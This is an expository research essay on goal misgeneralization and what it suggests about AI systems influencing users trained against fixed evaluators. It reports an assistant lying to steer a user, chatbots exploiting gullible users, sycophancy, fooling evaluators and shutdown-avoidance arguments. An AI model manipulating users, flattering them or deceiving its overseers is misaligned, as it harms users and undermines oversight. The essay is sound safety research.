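# Goal misgeneralization cases as evidence about AI attitudes toward influencing users

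## Background: proxy goals and users an agent cannot influence

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system gets correct feedback throughout training but learns the wrong goal, and then pursues that goal competently. It can occur when two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation. The feedback is then the same for both goals, and the difference appears only in a later situation where they lead to different behaviour. Researchers have documented the failure mostly in small game-playing agents, with a few cases in language models.

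Those cases bear on what an AI system that talks to people will do when it can change its evaluator, if it never could in training. Such a system often learns from scores given by a person or another model whose standards it cannot change. After release, it talks to users whose beliefs and tastes it can change.

### An assistant that books restaurants

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually met her friends over dinner, so the assistant booked restaurants.

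The assistant's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose actions, such as which booking to propose given a request and a calendar. The reward is a number used in training to rate how good an action was, say 1 for a booking Alice likes and 0 for one she doesn't. The evaluator, which assigns the reward, could be Alice or a model that predicts her ratings. If the developers stop updating that model before the assistant starts training against it, the model is a fixed evaluator, meaning that the policy's actions cannot change its standards during training.

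Then the pandemic comes and Alice wants video calls. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. Booking what Alice prefers (the designers' intended goal) and booking restaurants (a proxy goal) fit the assistant's training equally well, but now they call for different actions. Which goal the assistant has learned depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. If "reserve a table" is easier to learn than a particular person's wishes, training will tend to produce an assistant whose goal is to book restaurants.

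In the story, the assistant reminds Alice of the curry she has been missing. When she says she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID, and she gives in. Nobody had rewarded the assistant for lying; it lies only to get her to the restaurant. The story is invented and proves nothing about real systems, but it illustrates most parts of the problem.

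### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) published the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more reward. By the paper's definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward after a distribution shift but still acts in a goal-directed way.

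Almost any path through a maze can look purposeful, so Langosco and colleagues test whether a policy is goal-directed by computing two probabilities for the path τ it followed. The first, p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), sums over many candidate reward functions R. Each term is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the path, weighted by the prior plausibility η(R). The second, p_dev(τ), is the same sum over "devices", which are fixed rules of behaviour with no aim. The policy counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average in the new environment.

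Langosco and colleagues checked the formula on a small grid, using walkers whose type they already knew. For a walker that reliably went to where the goal used to be, the formula gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. For one that had memorized a single route and got stuck once its starting square moved, it gave 0.0674. But a walker that found the goal wherever it lay also got 0.9999, so the formula does not distinguish a right goal from a wrong one, and low reward is needed to identify the wrong one. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and in their bigger games they infer the goal from what the agent does.

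Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without using probabilities. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning (a better prompt, or a small amount of extra training) to do the task well there, relative to learning the task from scratch. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They describe their definition of capability as provisional.

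Shah and colleagues extend the idea to any learning system, with or without a reward, and add the condition that the system could do the intended task after slight tuning. Suppose a robot should clear every cup from a table but clears only the red ones because its camera cannot detect blue. It acts purposefully and earns little reward, which satisfies Langosco's definition, but Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure because slight tuning would not make it clear the blue cups. Likewise, a chatbot that flatters users because it cannot work out the right answer has a different defect from one that could give the answer after slight tuning but flatters them anyway.

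Neither definition requires the network to contain an explicit goal. Langosco and colleagues require only that the policy appear to optimize a different reward, and Shah and colleagues state that the model need not represent a goal internally or have any desire to pursue it. Similarly, an AI system's "attitude" toward influencing users is shorthand for a pattern in what the system does.

The definitions establish that training could yield the intended goal or the proxy, but, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, they do not predict which. Shah and colleagues also built many of their examples deliberately to display the failure, so counting examples cannot show how common it is. The two goals do not have to match perfectly in training. In the formal treatment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the proxy only has to call for similar behaviour there. *Understanding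 Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments as something to predict from how it was trained. It studies agents from over 100 different training pipelines, each in more than 250 such environments.

### Neighbouring failures

Capability failure is the easiest to distinguish. In one 3D environment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This kind of failure is usually less damaging. In that environment, an agent that does nothing scores around zero, while one that navigates skilfully to the wrong spheres scores well below zero.

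In reward misspecification, the reward itself scores unwanted behaviour highly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) recounts the case of a policy that was supposed to learn, from human ratings, to grab a ball with a claw. It learned instead to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the supervisors rewarded it. In goal misgeneralization, the unwanted behaviour scores badly under the same reward that trained the policy. The claw case also shows that a policy can fool a fixed evaluator, since it changed what the supervisors saw without changing what they were looking for.

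Language models that learn to manipulate users because it earns reward also belong under this heading. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a therapy-like setting, even when only 2% of those users were gullible, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else decent advice. A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic to the point of validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update three days after release. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up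 and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

In cases like these, the reward favoured the behaviour, which largely explains it. But a policy trained with a fixed evaluator cannot earn reward by changing the evaluator's standards. If it later tries to change people's standards, the reward alone cannot explain why, and goal misgeneralization becomes a plausible explanation. An evaluator whom the policy has persuaded will give it high scores, so "low reward" in the definition has to mean low by the standards the evaluator held before the policy influenced them.

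Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a network that itself runs a search, comparing possible plans against an objective it represents internally. The PlaNet agent, which Ngo and colleagues describe, illustrates such a search. At each step it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the reward and refines its plan. PlaNet's designers built that search in, whereas a mesa-optimizer acquires its search through training. Its objective might be exactly the intended one. A network with no search inside it can also misgeneralize its goal, which is why Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

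### Influence and manipulation

User influence is any change that a policy's actions cause in a user's beliefs, preferences or standards. The term does not imply wrongdoing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tutoring program that picks the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. Manipulation is the narrower case in which a policy uses user influence as a means to its ends, in ways the user would not endorse. It can happen without any false statements, as when someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane tells him about real recent crashes.

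Researchers disagree about where manipulation begins. Carroll and colleagues find that existing accounts define it by incentives, intent, covertness and harm, none of which is easy to measure. They rely on covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and agrees to it, and from coercion, where the person knows but does not agree. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, instead focus on how the influence affects reasoning. Rational persuasion gives people evidence to weigh, while manipulation bypasses their ability to weigh it, which they consider a harm even when the attempt fails.

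The same Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. The model produced manipulative behaviour when prompted to, and conversations with it changed what participants believed and did. How often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. So the model can manipulate people, at least under instruction and in experimental conditions. This is only weak evidence about what a model tends to do with its users when nobody has asked it to manipulate them.

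### Why designers try to remove the incentive

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines an incentive for a behaviour as existing when the behaviour raises the reward during training. A policy may never act on an incentive, because training was too short or because it settled on another decent strategy first, but designers would still prefer that the incentive didn't exist. The paper gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a system kept showing them to him. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, because he doesn't want to see it. It gains 100 points each time after that, because the score now reflects his changed preferences. Its total is zero after two showings and positive after three, so over three or more steps the highest-scoring policy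 makes Bob want conspiracy theories.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) doubt that anyone can write a reward that penalizes bad influence on something like political beliefs, since somebody would have to specify which beliefs users ought to hold, and even trying may be unethical. They prefer to cut the causal path from the policy's actions, through the user's preferences, to the reward. An earlier proposal of this type learns a model of the user's preferences, freezes it, and uses the frozen model as a fixed evaluator. Their path-specific objectives generalize this idea.

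Freezing the evaluator does not ensure that it uses the right preferences. Carroll and colleagues show that if the developers take their snapshot after Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, the best-scoring policy keeps feeding him conspiracy theories forever.

### Indifferent, averse, approval-maximizing

Suppose the snapshot is good, and that influence never raised or lowered the policy's reward in training. Once the policy can influence people, it might be indifferent, giving influence no weight. It might be averse, treating influence as bad and sacrificing some of its other aims to leave users as they were. Or it might be approval-maximizing, using influence whenever that raises the score, as the system that converts Bob does.

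Farquhar and colleagues distinguish an agent that does not intend to affect something from an agent that tries not to affect it, which are easily confused. Removing an incentive aims at the first. In their example, an agent is hurrying to an ice cream before it melts, and someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximizer pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. An agent without the incentive to affect the person goes the long way round, because it gives no weight to what pushing would gain. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, it takes the short path at once. An agent that tries not to affect the person would go to some trouble to avoid the accident.

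An indifferent agent can therefore still do harm. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation of content recommendation, users' tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw.

When a policy cannot influence its evaluator, it can behave the same way whichever of these attitudes it has. Shah and colleagues observe that many features of the world always stay constant during training (there is no pandemic or major war, and clean water is cheap in rich countries) and that a learned goal may depend on these features in ways nobody wanted. An evaluator that the policy cannot influence is another such feature. The position of the coin was also one in CoinRun, a video game in which agents were trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed somewhere else, the agents mostly ran past it.

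## CoinRun and the cheese maze: a feature that never varied in training

CoinRun is a platform game like Sonic, but much simpler. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past lava, buzzsaws and moving monsters to reach a single coin. Hitting an obstacle kills the player. The level ends when the player dies, takes the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents could cope with levels they had never seen. A program generates each level from a number called the "seed", so researchers can create as many different levels as they need.

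The coin is the only source of reward, so collecting it is the intended goal and running to the right is the proxy goal. The two are easy to mix up because the coin in the original game is always at the far right, and a good player spends most of the level running towards it.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent was a neural network that chose each move from the pixels on the screen, with no memory of earlier frames. It got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin lay in a random reachable spot.

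In levels where the coin had been moved, the agent still played competently, clearing the obstacles and reaching the end, usually without the coin. In slides for a conference talk, Langosco and colleagues compare this with changing the contrast of the image the agent received in the same game, which caused a capability failure.

A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation, where the intended goal and the proxy goal require different actions. The agent trained on 100,000 levels without encountering one. Those levels varied in layout and dangers, so the agent could play levels it hadn't seen before, but no amount of such variety would have separated the coin from the end of the level. Adding even a small share of levels with misplaced coins changes the result considerably.

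### How often a blind policy would hit the coin

Coins often lie on the way to the end of the level, so even an agent that ignores them will run into some. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their trained agent missed visible coins less often than that, even though every coin in its training had been at the end of the level. The coin seems to have influenced the agent slightly, though not enough to stop it from generally running past.

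*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. For comparison, they wrote a crude policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, and it collected the coin in 55.50%. They think the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

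It makes little sense to compare their percentages directly with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline and got very different scores. In both studies, the agent mostly behaved as if the coin weren't there, but it's unclear whether the coin attracted the agent slightly or not at all.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote their paper to present a proprietary correction method, and Armstrong works for a company, Aligned AI, but the replication doesn't depend on that method. The corrected agent is still useful for comparison. It collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, and it went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had kept jumping at the wall. An agent that seeks the coin can therefore do noticeably better than 59%, though the corrected agent also had some extra practice on levels of the test type, which may account for part of its lead.

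### Right, or to the right-hand wall?

An agent that runs to the end of every level might have learned to move right or to go to the tall wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues ran two tests to find out which. Both tests rely on their agent having two outputs that share most of one network.

One output, the actor, is the policy, which chooses the next move. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come from the current screen. During training, this estimate helps determine whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. After training, it plays no part in choosing moves. The critic is part of the agent and separate from the evaluator, which in CoinRun is the rule that awards 10 points for the coin.

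Langosco and colleagues first tested the critic by comparing its average estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels affected the estimate most. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though the maps don't rule out some effect from the coin.

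An earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), had suggested the opposite. It examined how the internal features of an ordinary CoinRun agent affected its value estimate. One feature appeared to detect coins, and the coin appeared to raise the estimate. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) took that published agent and moved the coin. The agent ran past it to the end of the level, as their own agent had, and the coin generally stopped raising the estimate. Anyone who had inspected this agent only on its training levels could reasonably have concluded that it was after the coin.

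Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind the earlier study, commented on the post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he questioned the analysis of its internal features. The agent had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the test levels differed from its training levels more than jbkjr and Langosco had realized. They had also used the levels with moved coins to select which features to examine, so they could have missed a coin feature that still had a weak effect. The comparison of 950 images avoids this second problem because it doesn't select any features.

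For the second test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept moving right and went through. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. A policy that went wherever the critic's estimate was highest would have stopped there, or turned back after passing through. So the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to expect reward near the wall, but neither had learned the goal of getting the coin.

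Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, but they don't explain why. A plausible explanation is that the two outputs do different jobs. The actor has to choose a move, and moving right is a good choice on most training screens. jbkjr and Langosco suggested that training favours this rule because it is so simple in terms of actions. The critic has to produce a number that rises as the reward gets closer, so it needs a visible sign that the end is near, and the large wall provides one. The two proxies, moving right and getting close to the wall, could not conflict in training because the episode ended at the coin and there was nothing for the agent to reach beyond the wall.

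One training run with one reward therefore produced two proxies in the same agent. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could go wrong in this way even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation, so a system might accurately predict what will earn reward and still pursue something else.

### The cheese in the corner

In another experiment, the agent is a mouse in a maze and is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. A program again generates the mazes, which have no loops, so there is exactly one direct route between any two squares. In the ordinary version, the cheese can be anywhere. Following an idea from the researcher Evan Hubinger, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Its ability to navigate had generalized, since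 reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze requires taking the correct turn at every junction.

jbkjr and Langosco at first put this result in the same category as CoinRun, as a case where the agent had found a simple rule of action to replace the reward. A commenter on their post, adamShimi, objected that navigating to a corner seems much more complex than always moving right. In a maze, the mouse sometimes has to go left or down to make progress. The 2022 paper separates the two cases. It describes the CoinRun policy's proxy as a direction and the maze policy's proxy as a location.

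Langosco and colleagues ran the value-estimate and permeable-wall tests only in CoinRun, so their only evidence for the maze proxy is where the mouse goes. A later study examined the internals of a closely related network.

### Inside a maze network

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks, each with the cheese placed at random within a square region at the top right of the maze. The regions ranged from 1×1, which always put the cheese in the corner, to 15×15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the 3.5-million-parameter network trained with the 5×5 region.

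The size of the region where the cheese appears in training affects what the network could have learned. If the cheese is always in one square, the mouse can reach it without ever detecting it. The 5×5 network needed some way of detecting cheese, because the mouse still had to find the right square after reaching the region.

With the cheese anywhere in the maze, this network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner. In a few mazes it did neither. Mini and colleagues wanted to know whether its choices followed a pattern. They collected 5,239 mazes containing a "decision square", where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner part ways, and left out mazes whose cheese lay in the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. They then fitted a formula that predicts the outcome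 from three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

This formula was right 82.4% of the time. The greater each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese.

The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, whereas removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. So the mouse was more strongly attracted to cheese that was closer to where cheese had been in training. The straight-line distance from the decision square is a surprising predictor, because a mouse can't walk through walls and an ideal policy would generally depend only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers the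 mouse to pursue it, although they are less confident that this distance affects the mouse's decisions than they are about the number of steps.

They then looked for the cheese inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers laid out like a map of the maze. They picked out, by eye, 11 channels with high values at the cheese's location. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's choices, they replaced the values in them with values from a different maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the second figure should have been close to zero, so they probably carry some other information too.

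Mini and colleagues could also steer the mouse by setting a single number in one channel to a high value, which often made it ignore the real cheese and go to the matching spot in the maze. They scored the steering by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct route to a target square, so a mouse certain to take that route would score 1. In mazes of 13×13 squares, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find. It was harder to steer the mouse to targets far from its usual path to the top right corner.

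The researchers also steered the mouse by recording the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze and subtracting the difference as the mouse moved. In most of the mazes they examined, the mouse then behaved as if the cheese were hidden. A similar procedure strengthened its tendency to go to the corner, and combining the two procedures produced both effects. The network's tendencies to go to the cheese and to the corner are therefore at least partly separate, and someone can change one while leaving the other in place.

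No single goal in plain words describes this network. "Go to the cheese" fails in over a quarter of the mazes, and "go to the corner" fails in most of the rest. Mini and colleagues describe it as having several goals that depend on context. A single score could trade the cheese off against the corner, but it would have to include distances that no designer would have thought to include. The fixed-corner network seems simpler. Mini and colleagues briefly examined the other networks and found that those trained with 1×1 and 2×2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5×5 squares.

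*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends this work to mazes with several targets. The network selected a target mainly through strongly negative activity in the matching region of its internal map, not through specialised channels. This activity became much more positive once the agent had collected the target.

### Later mazes

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reproduces the corner maze in newly written code, with the cheese in the top left corner. The mouse receives a grid of yes-or-no values instead of a picture. Standard training, with the cheese always or nearly always in the corner, again produced a mouse that was good at reaching the corner but bad at reaching the cheese when it was elsewhere, so the original result doesn't seem to be a quirk of one program or of how a network processes images. In a variant, the cheese lay on a dish during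 training. When the researchers separated the two, the mouse went for the dish, which shows that the proxy can be an object as well as a place.

The agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* learned to find a particular coloured shape in a maze, or first one and then another. They never had to choose between two objects in training. The researchers then put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which they reached first. The agents had acquired fairly consistent preferences. Using three quarters of the pairs, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached first more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

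### Standards that never moved

When a policy trains with a fixed evaluator, the user's standards never vary, like the coin's position in CoinRun's training levels. A policy that serves people's existing standards can then earn the same reward as one that would change those standards to raise its score, just as going for the coin earned the same reward as running right.

Training on many kinds of conversation doesn't remove this problem by itself. A chatbot may become very capable by practising on thousands of topics with all sorts of simulated users. But if it can't change the evaluator's standards in any of those conversations, its training has the same gap as the 100,000 CoinRun levels, which varied in almost everything except where the coin was.

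Looking inside the chatbot during training might not settle the matter either. The coin appeared to raise the CoinRun agent's value estimate as long as it stayed in its usual place, and a chatbot might similarly seem to value what its users want as long as those wants stay fixed. The 5×5 maze network also suggests that the chatbot might have no single attitude toward influence. It might respect users' existing standards in most conversations and try to change them in others, depending on details that nobody thought important.

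The likelihood of any of this depends on how often a feature that stays fixed in training leads to goal misgeneralization when it varies later. Shah and colleagues called for measuring the fraction of such features that do.

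## Why training with a fixed evaluator leaves the attitude toward influence open

An agent's behaviour in training usually fits many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call all of these goals together the training-compatible goal set. They divide states, the situations the agent could be in, into those it visited during training and those it didn't, and they define a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state. A goal belongs to the set if, in every visited state, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward under that goal.

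For CoinRun, Krakovna and Kramar include both the coin goal and the end-of-level goal in the set. The set also contains stranger goals. If ties count, it includes a list that gives every state the same reward, because no action is then better than the one the agent takes.

Krakovna and Kramar note that a goal that fits an agent's training behaviour still fits it if the rewards of unvisited states are shuffled among themselves. However, an unvisited state can take any reward only if no action in a visited state leads to it. Suppose a training level has a side door that the agent always runs past, and a goal puts a reward of a million behind it. Under that goal, running past the door is a terrible move, so the goal doesn't fit the agent's behaviour. CoinRun levels with the coin in the middle meet the condition, since no move in one level carries the agent into another.

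A fixed evaluator's standards never change, by definition, so no state visited in training leads to one where they have. A goal compatible with training can therefore assign positive, negative or zero value to a change in those standards.

Krakovna and Kramar go on to argue that trained agents would probably avoid being shut down. For this argument, they assume that training picks a goal from the set at random, but the definition of the set doesn't depend on that assumption.

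### When feedback is perfect

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have exactly the same best policies under all the conditions used in training. The list that rewards every state equally fails this test because it makes every policy a best policy.

They then prove a general result about training environments that are ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal that sharply disagrees with it elsewhere. If the training method could return any agent that does perfectly in such an environment, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, though the theorem doesn't establish how likely this is.

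Friedl and colleagues' main application closely resembles training with a fixed evaluator. An agent predicts whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, an agent that reports what it believes about the code gets the same reward as one that reports what the engineer would conclude. The two give different answers when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator even if all the feedback was correct. In their example, the evaluator starts making mistakes because the code gets harder. A policy could also cause mistakes by persuading the evaluator to lower their standards, and perfect feedback in training would reveal just as little about that policy.

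### An invented tutor

In an invented example, an AI system tutors a student in French for 10 turns and gets a rating between 0 and 1 for each turn. Good teaching earns 0.8. In training, the ratings come from a frozen model of the student, and the tutor has no action that could change anyone's standards. The best it can do is teach well every turn, which earns 10 × 0.8 = 8.0. An indifferent tutor, an averse tutor and an approval-maximizing tutor all do this and earn 8.0.

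After release, the tutor works with a real student and can now use one turn to persuade the student that half-correct French is all anybody needs. The student learns nothing in that turn and rates it 0.6, but is then so easy to please that each of the nine remaining turns earns 1.0. The total is 0.6 + 9 × 1.0 = 9.6.

The approval-maximizing tutor accepts, because 9.6 is more than 8.0. The indifferent tutor gives no weight to the change in the student, so it still scores every turn by the old standard. The offer is then worth 0.6 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.8, which is less than 8.0, so the tutor declines. The averse tutor also declines, because it subtracts a penalty, say 0.2, from the same 7.8 for shifting the student's standards.

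Suppose the student asks whether grammar drills are worth the effort. A balanced answer earns the usual 0.8. An answer that gives only the arguments against drills earns 0.85, even by the old standard, but also leaves the student caring less about grammar. Later ratings stay at 0.8 either way, so the balanced answer totals 8.0 and the one-sided answer totals 0.85 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.05. The indifferent tutor gives the one-sided answer because its total is higher, and the change in the student doesn't count for or against it. The averse tutor subtracts its 0.2 penalty, which lowers the one-sided total to 7.85, and gives the balanced answer.

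| Tutor | Teaching as in training | Persuading the student to accept rough French | Giving the one-sided answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 8.0 | 7.8, declines | 8.05, accepts |
| Averse | 8.0 | 7.6, declines | 7.85, declines |
| Approval-maximizing | 8.0 | 9.6, accepts | 8.05, accepts |

Two of these ways of scoring correspond to rewards that Carroll and colleagues define formally. Their "real-time reward" judges each step by the standards the person has at that step, as the approval-maximizing tutor does. Their "initial reward" judges every step by the standards the person had at the start, as the indifferent tutor does. They prove that, in simple settings where the person can change once and never change back, maximizing real-time reward leads to influence whenever the long-run average reward is higher after the change and the planning horizon is long enough. Three turns are enough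 for the approval-maximizing tutor, which then earns 2.6 by persuading the student and 2.4 by ordinary teaching. The indifferent tutor earns 0.2 less by persuading the student than by ordinary teaching, however long the conversation lasts.

By the old standard, a loss of 0.2 out of 8.0 is small. Friedl and colleagues would not count it as goal misgeneralization, because their definition requires a result far worse than the best available. But once the student gives 1.0 to everything, the ratings no longer give the tutor a reason to teach well. If its work drops to a level the old standard would rate 0.3, its total by that standard falls to 0.6 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.3, while its ratings still add up to 9.6.

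Indifference is sometimes the less safe attitude. Suppose the one-sided answer makes the student slightly harder to please, so that each later turn earns 0.79. For the approval-maximizing tutor, the one-sided answer now totals 0.85 + 9 × 0.79 = 7.96, so it gives the balanced answer. The indifferent tutor ignores the change, so its total for the one-sided answer stays at 8.05 and it gives that answer. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar effect with clickbait, which wins clicks at once but reduces users' trust in the recommender. A system that looks one step ahead always shows clickbait, while one that looks further ahead doesn't.

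Scoring by the old standard doesn't rule out deliberate influence either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to become a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that scores by his initial wishes encourages him to do it, and keeps encouraging him after he comes to dislike being a poet, because it still scores by those wishes.

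Aversion is hard to specify because the penalty has to cover changes in the student's standards but not changes in what the student knows. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that requires people's standards to develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the only policy that satisfies it is to do nothing. The size of the penalty also matters, because with a penalty below 0.05, even the averse tutor would give the one-sided answer.

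### Why more training doesn't change the odds

Suppose an observer starts with odds of 5:3:2 (50%, 30% and 20%) that the tutor will turn out indifferent, averse or approval-maximizing. The observer then watches the training and updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each number in the odds by the probability that a tutor with that attitude would have behaved as this one did.

In training, all three tutors behave identically, so this probability is the same for each of them. If it is *q* for one episode, the odds after *n* episodes are 5*q*ⁿ : 3*q*ⁿ : 2*q*ⁿ. The *q*ⁿ cancels out, so the odds stay at 5:3:2 however many episodes the observer watches.

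The observer would learn more from one turn with the right offer. If the tutor declined to persuade the student, the odds would become 5:3:0. If it then gave the one-sided answer, only indifference would be left. But these are distinguishing situations, and the tutor's training has none. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a way to make better use of rare distinguishing situations, but it assumes that developers can train in them once they have found them. It acknowledges that other assumptions may be needed if no level available before release is a distinguishing one.

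The calculation describes what an observer can learn from the ratings. It doesn't describe how training changes a network, and longer training might still make one attitude more likely through inductive bias.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. He argues that an agent's behavior in new situations is much less open than this assumption suggests. He asks the reader to imagine coming across an unattended pet albino snake. Most people would walk away, though they have never been in that situation and could also steal the snake or scare children with it. Listing more bad options hardly makes walking away less likely, because people have learned from experience that stealing is wrong. Thorstad says that leading AI systems also learn to recognize things like theft,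 and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

This is a good argument against equal odds, and Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the random choice among their simplifying assumptions. But the tutor's odds were never equal, and odds of 98:1:1 would also have stayed the same. Thorstad gives a reason to think the odds may be favourable from the start.

The strength of that reason depends on whether the training included anything like the garden snake. If the evaluator marks down visibly manipulative replies, the tutor gets some relevant experience. The three attitudes may then no longer receive the same reward in every episode, and the odds can change. A tutor that could never gain anything by changing a person's standards has less experience to generalize from. Thorstad himself accepts that giving AI systems ample experience of shutdown requests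 in training could be worthwhile, because current methods may provide little of it.

### Three kinds of training

Developers can remove the incentive to influence people without removing the opportunity, and this affects what the policy learns. There are three cases to separate:

- The influencing action is absent, as in the tutor's training. Sometimes the episodes are simply too short. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence which takes a certain number of steps can't happen in a shorter training episode.
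- The action is present but has no effect. The tutor can make its speech in favour of rough French, but a frozen model rates the speech and then rates the next turn exactly as it would have done anyway.
- The action has an effect that earns no credit. The tutor trains with real students whose standards do drop, but the training method judges each action by that turn's rating alone.

The evaluator is fixed only if the learner can't act on it or if acting on it has no effect. In the terms of *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), the incentive to influence the evaluator is then absent, because influence wouldn't improve the score. When influence works but earns no credit, the incentive is present but hidden, so the learner behaves as if it weren't there. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues (2022) also withhold credit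 for influence that would have worked.

If the tutor never takes the action in training, training neither encourages nor discourages it. If it does, the effect depends on which of its two options it tries. The speech is rated 0.6 where ordinary teaching would get 0.8, and no later gain makes up for the difference, so training makes the speech rarer. The one-sided answer is rated 0.85 where the balanced one would get 0.8, so training makes it more common. The tutor gets that reward for pleasing the student and would get it even if nobody's standards shifted. But when it later gives the same answer to a real student, that student's standards do shift.

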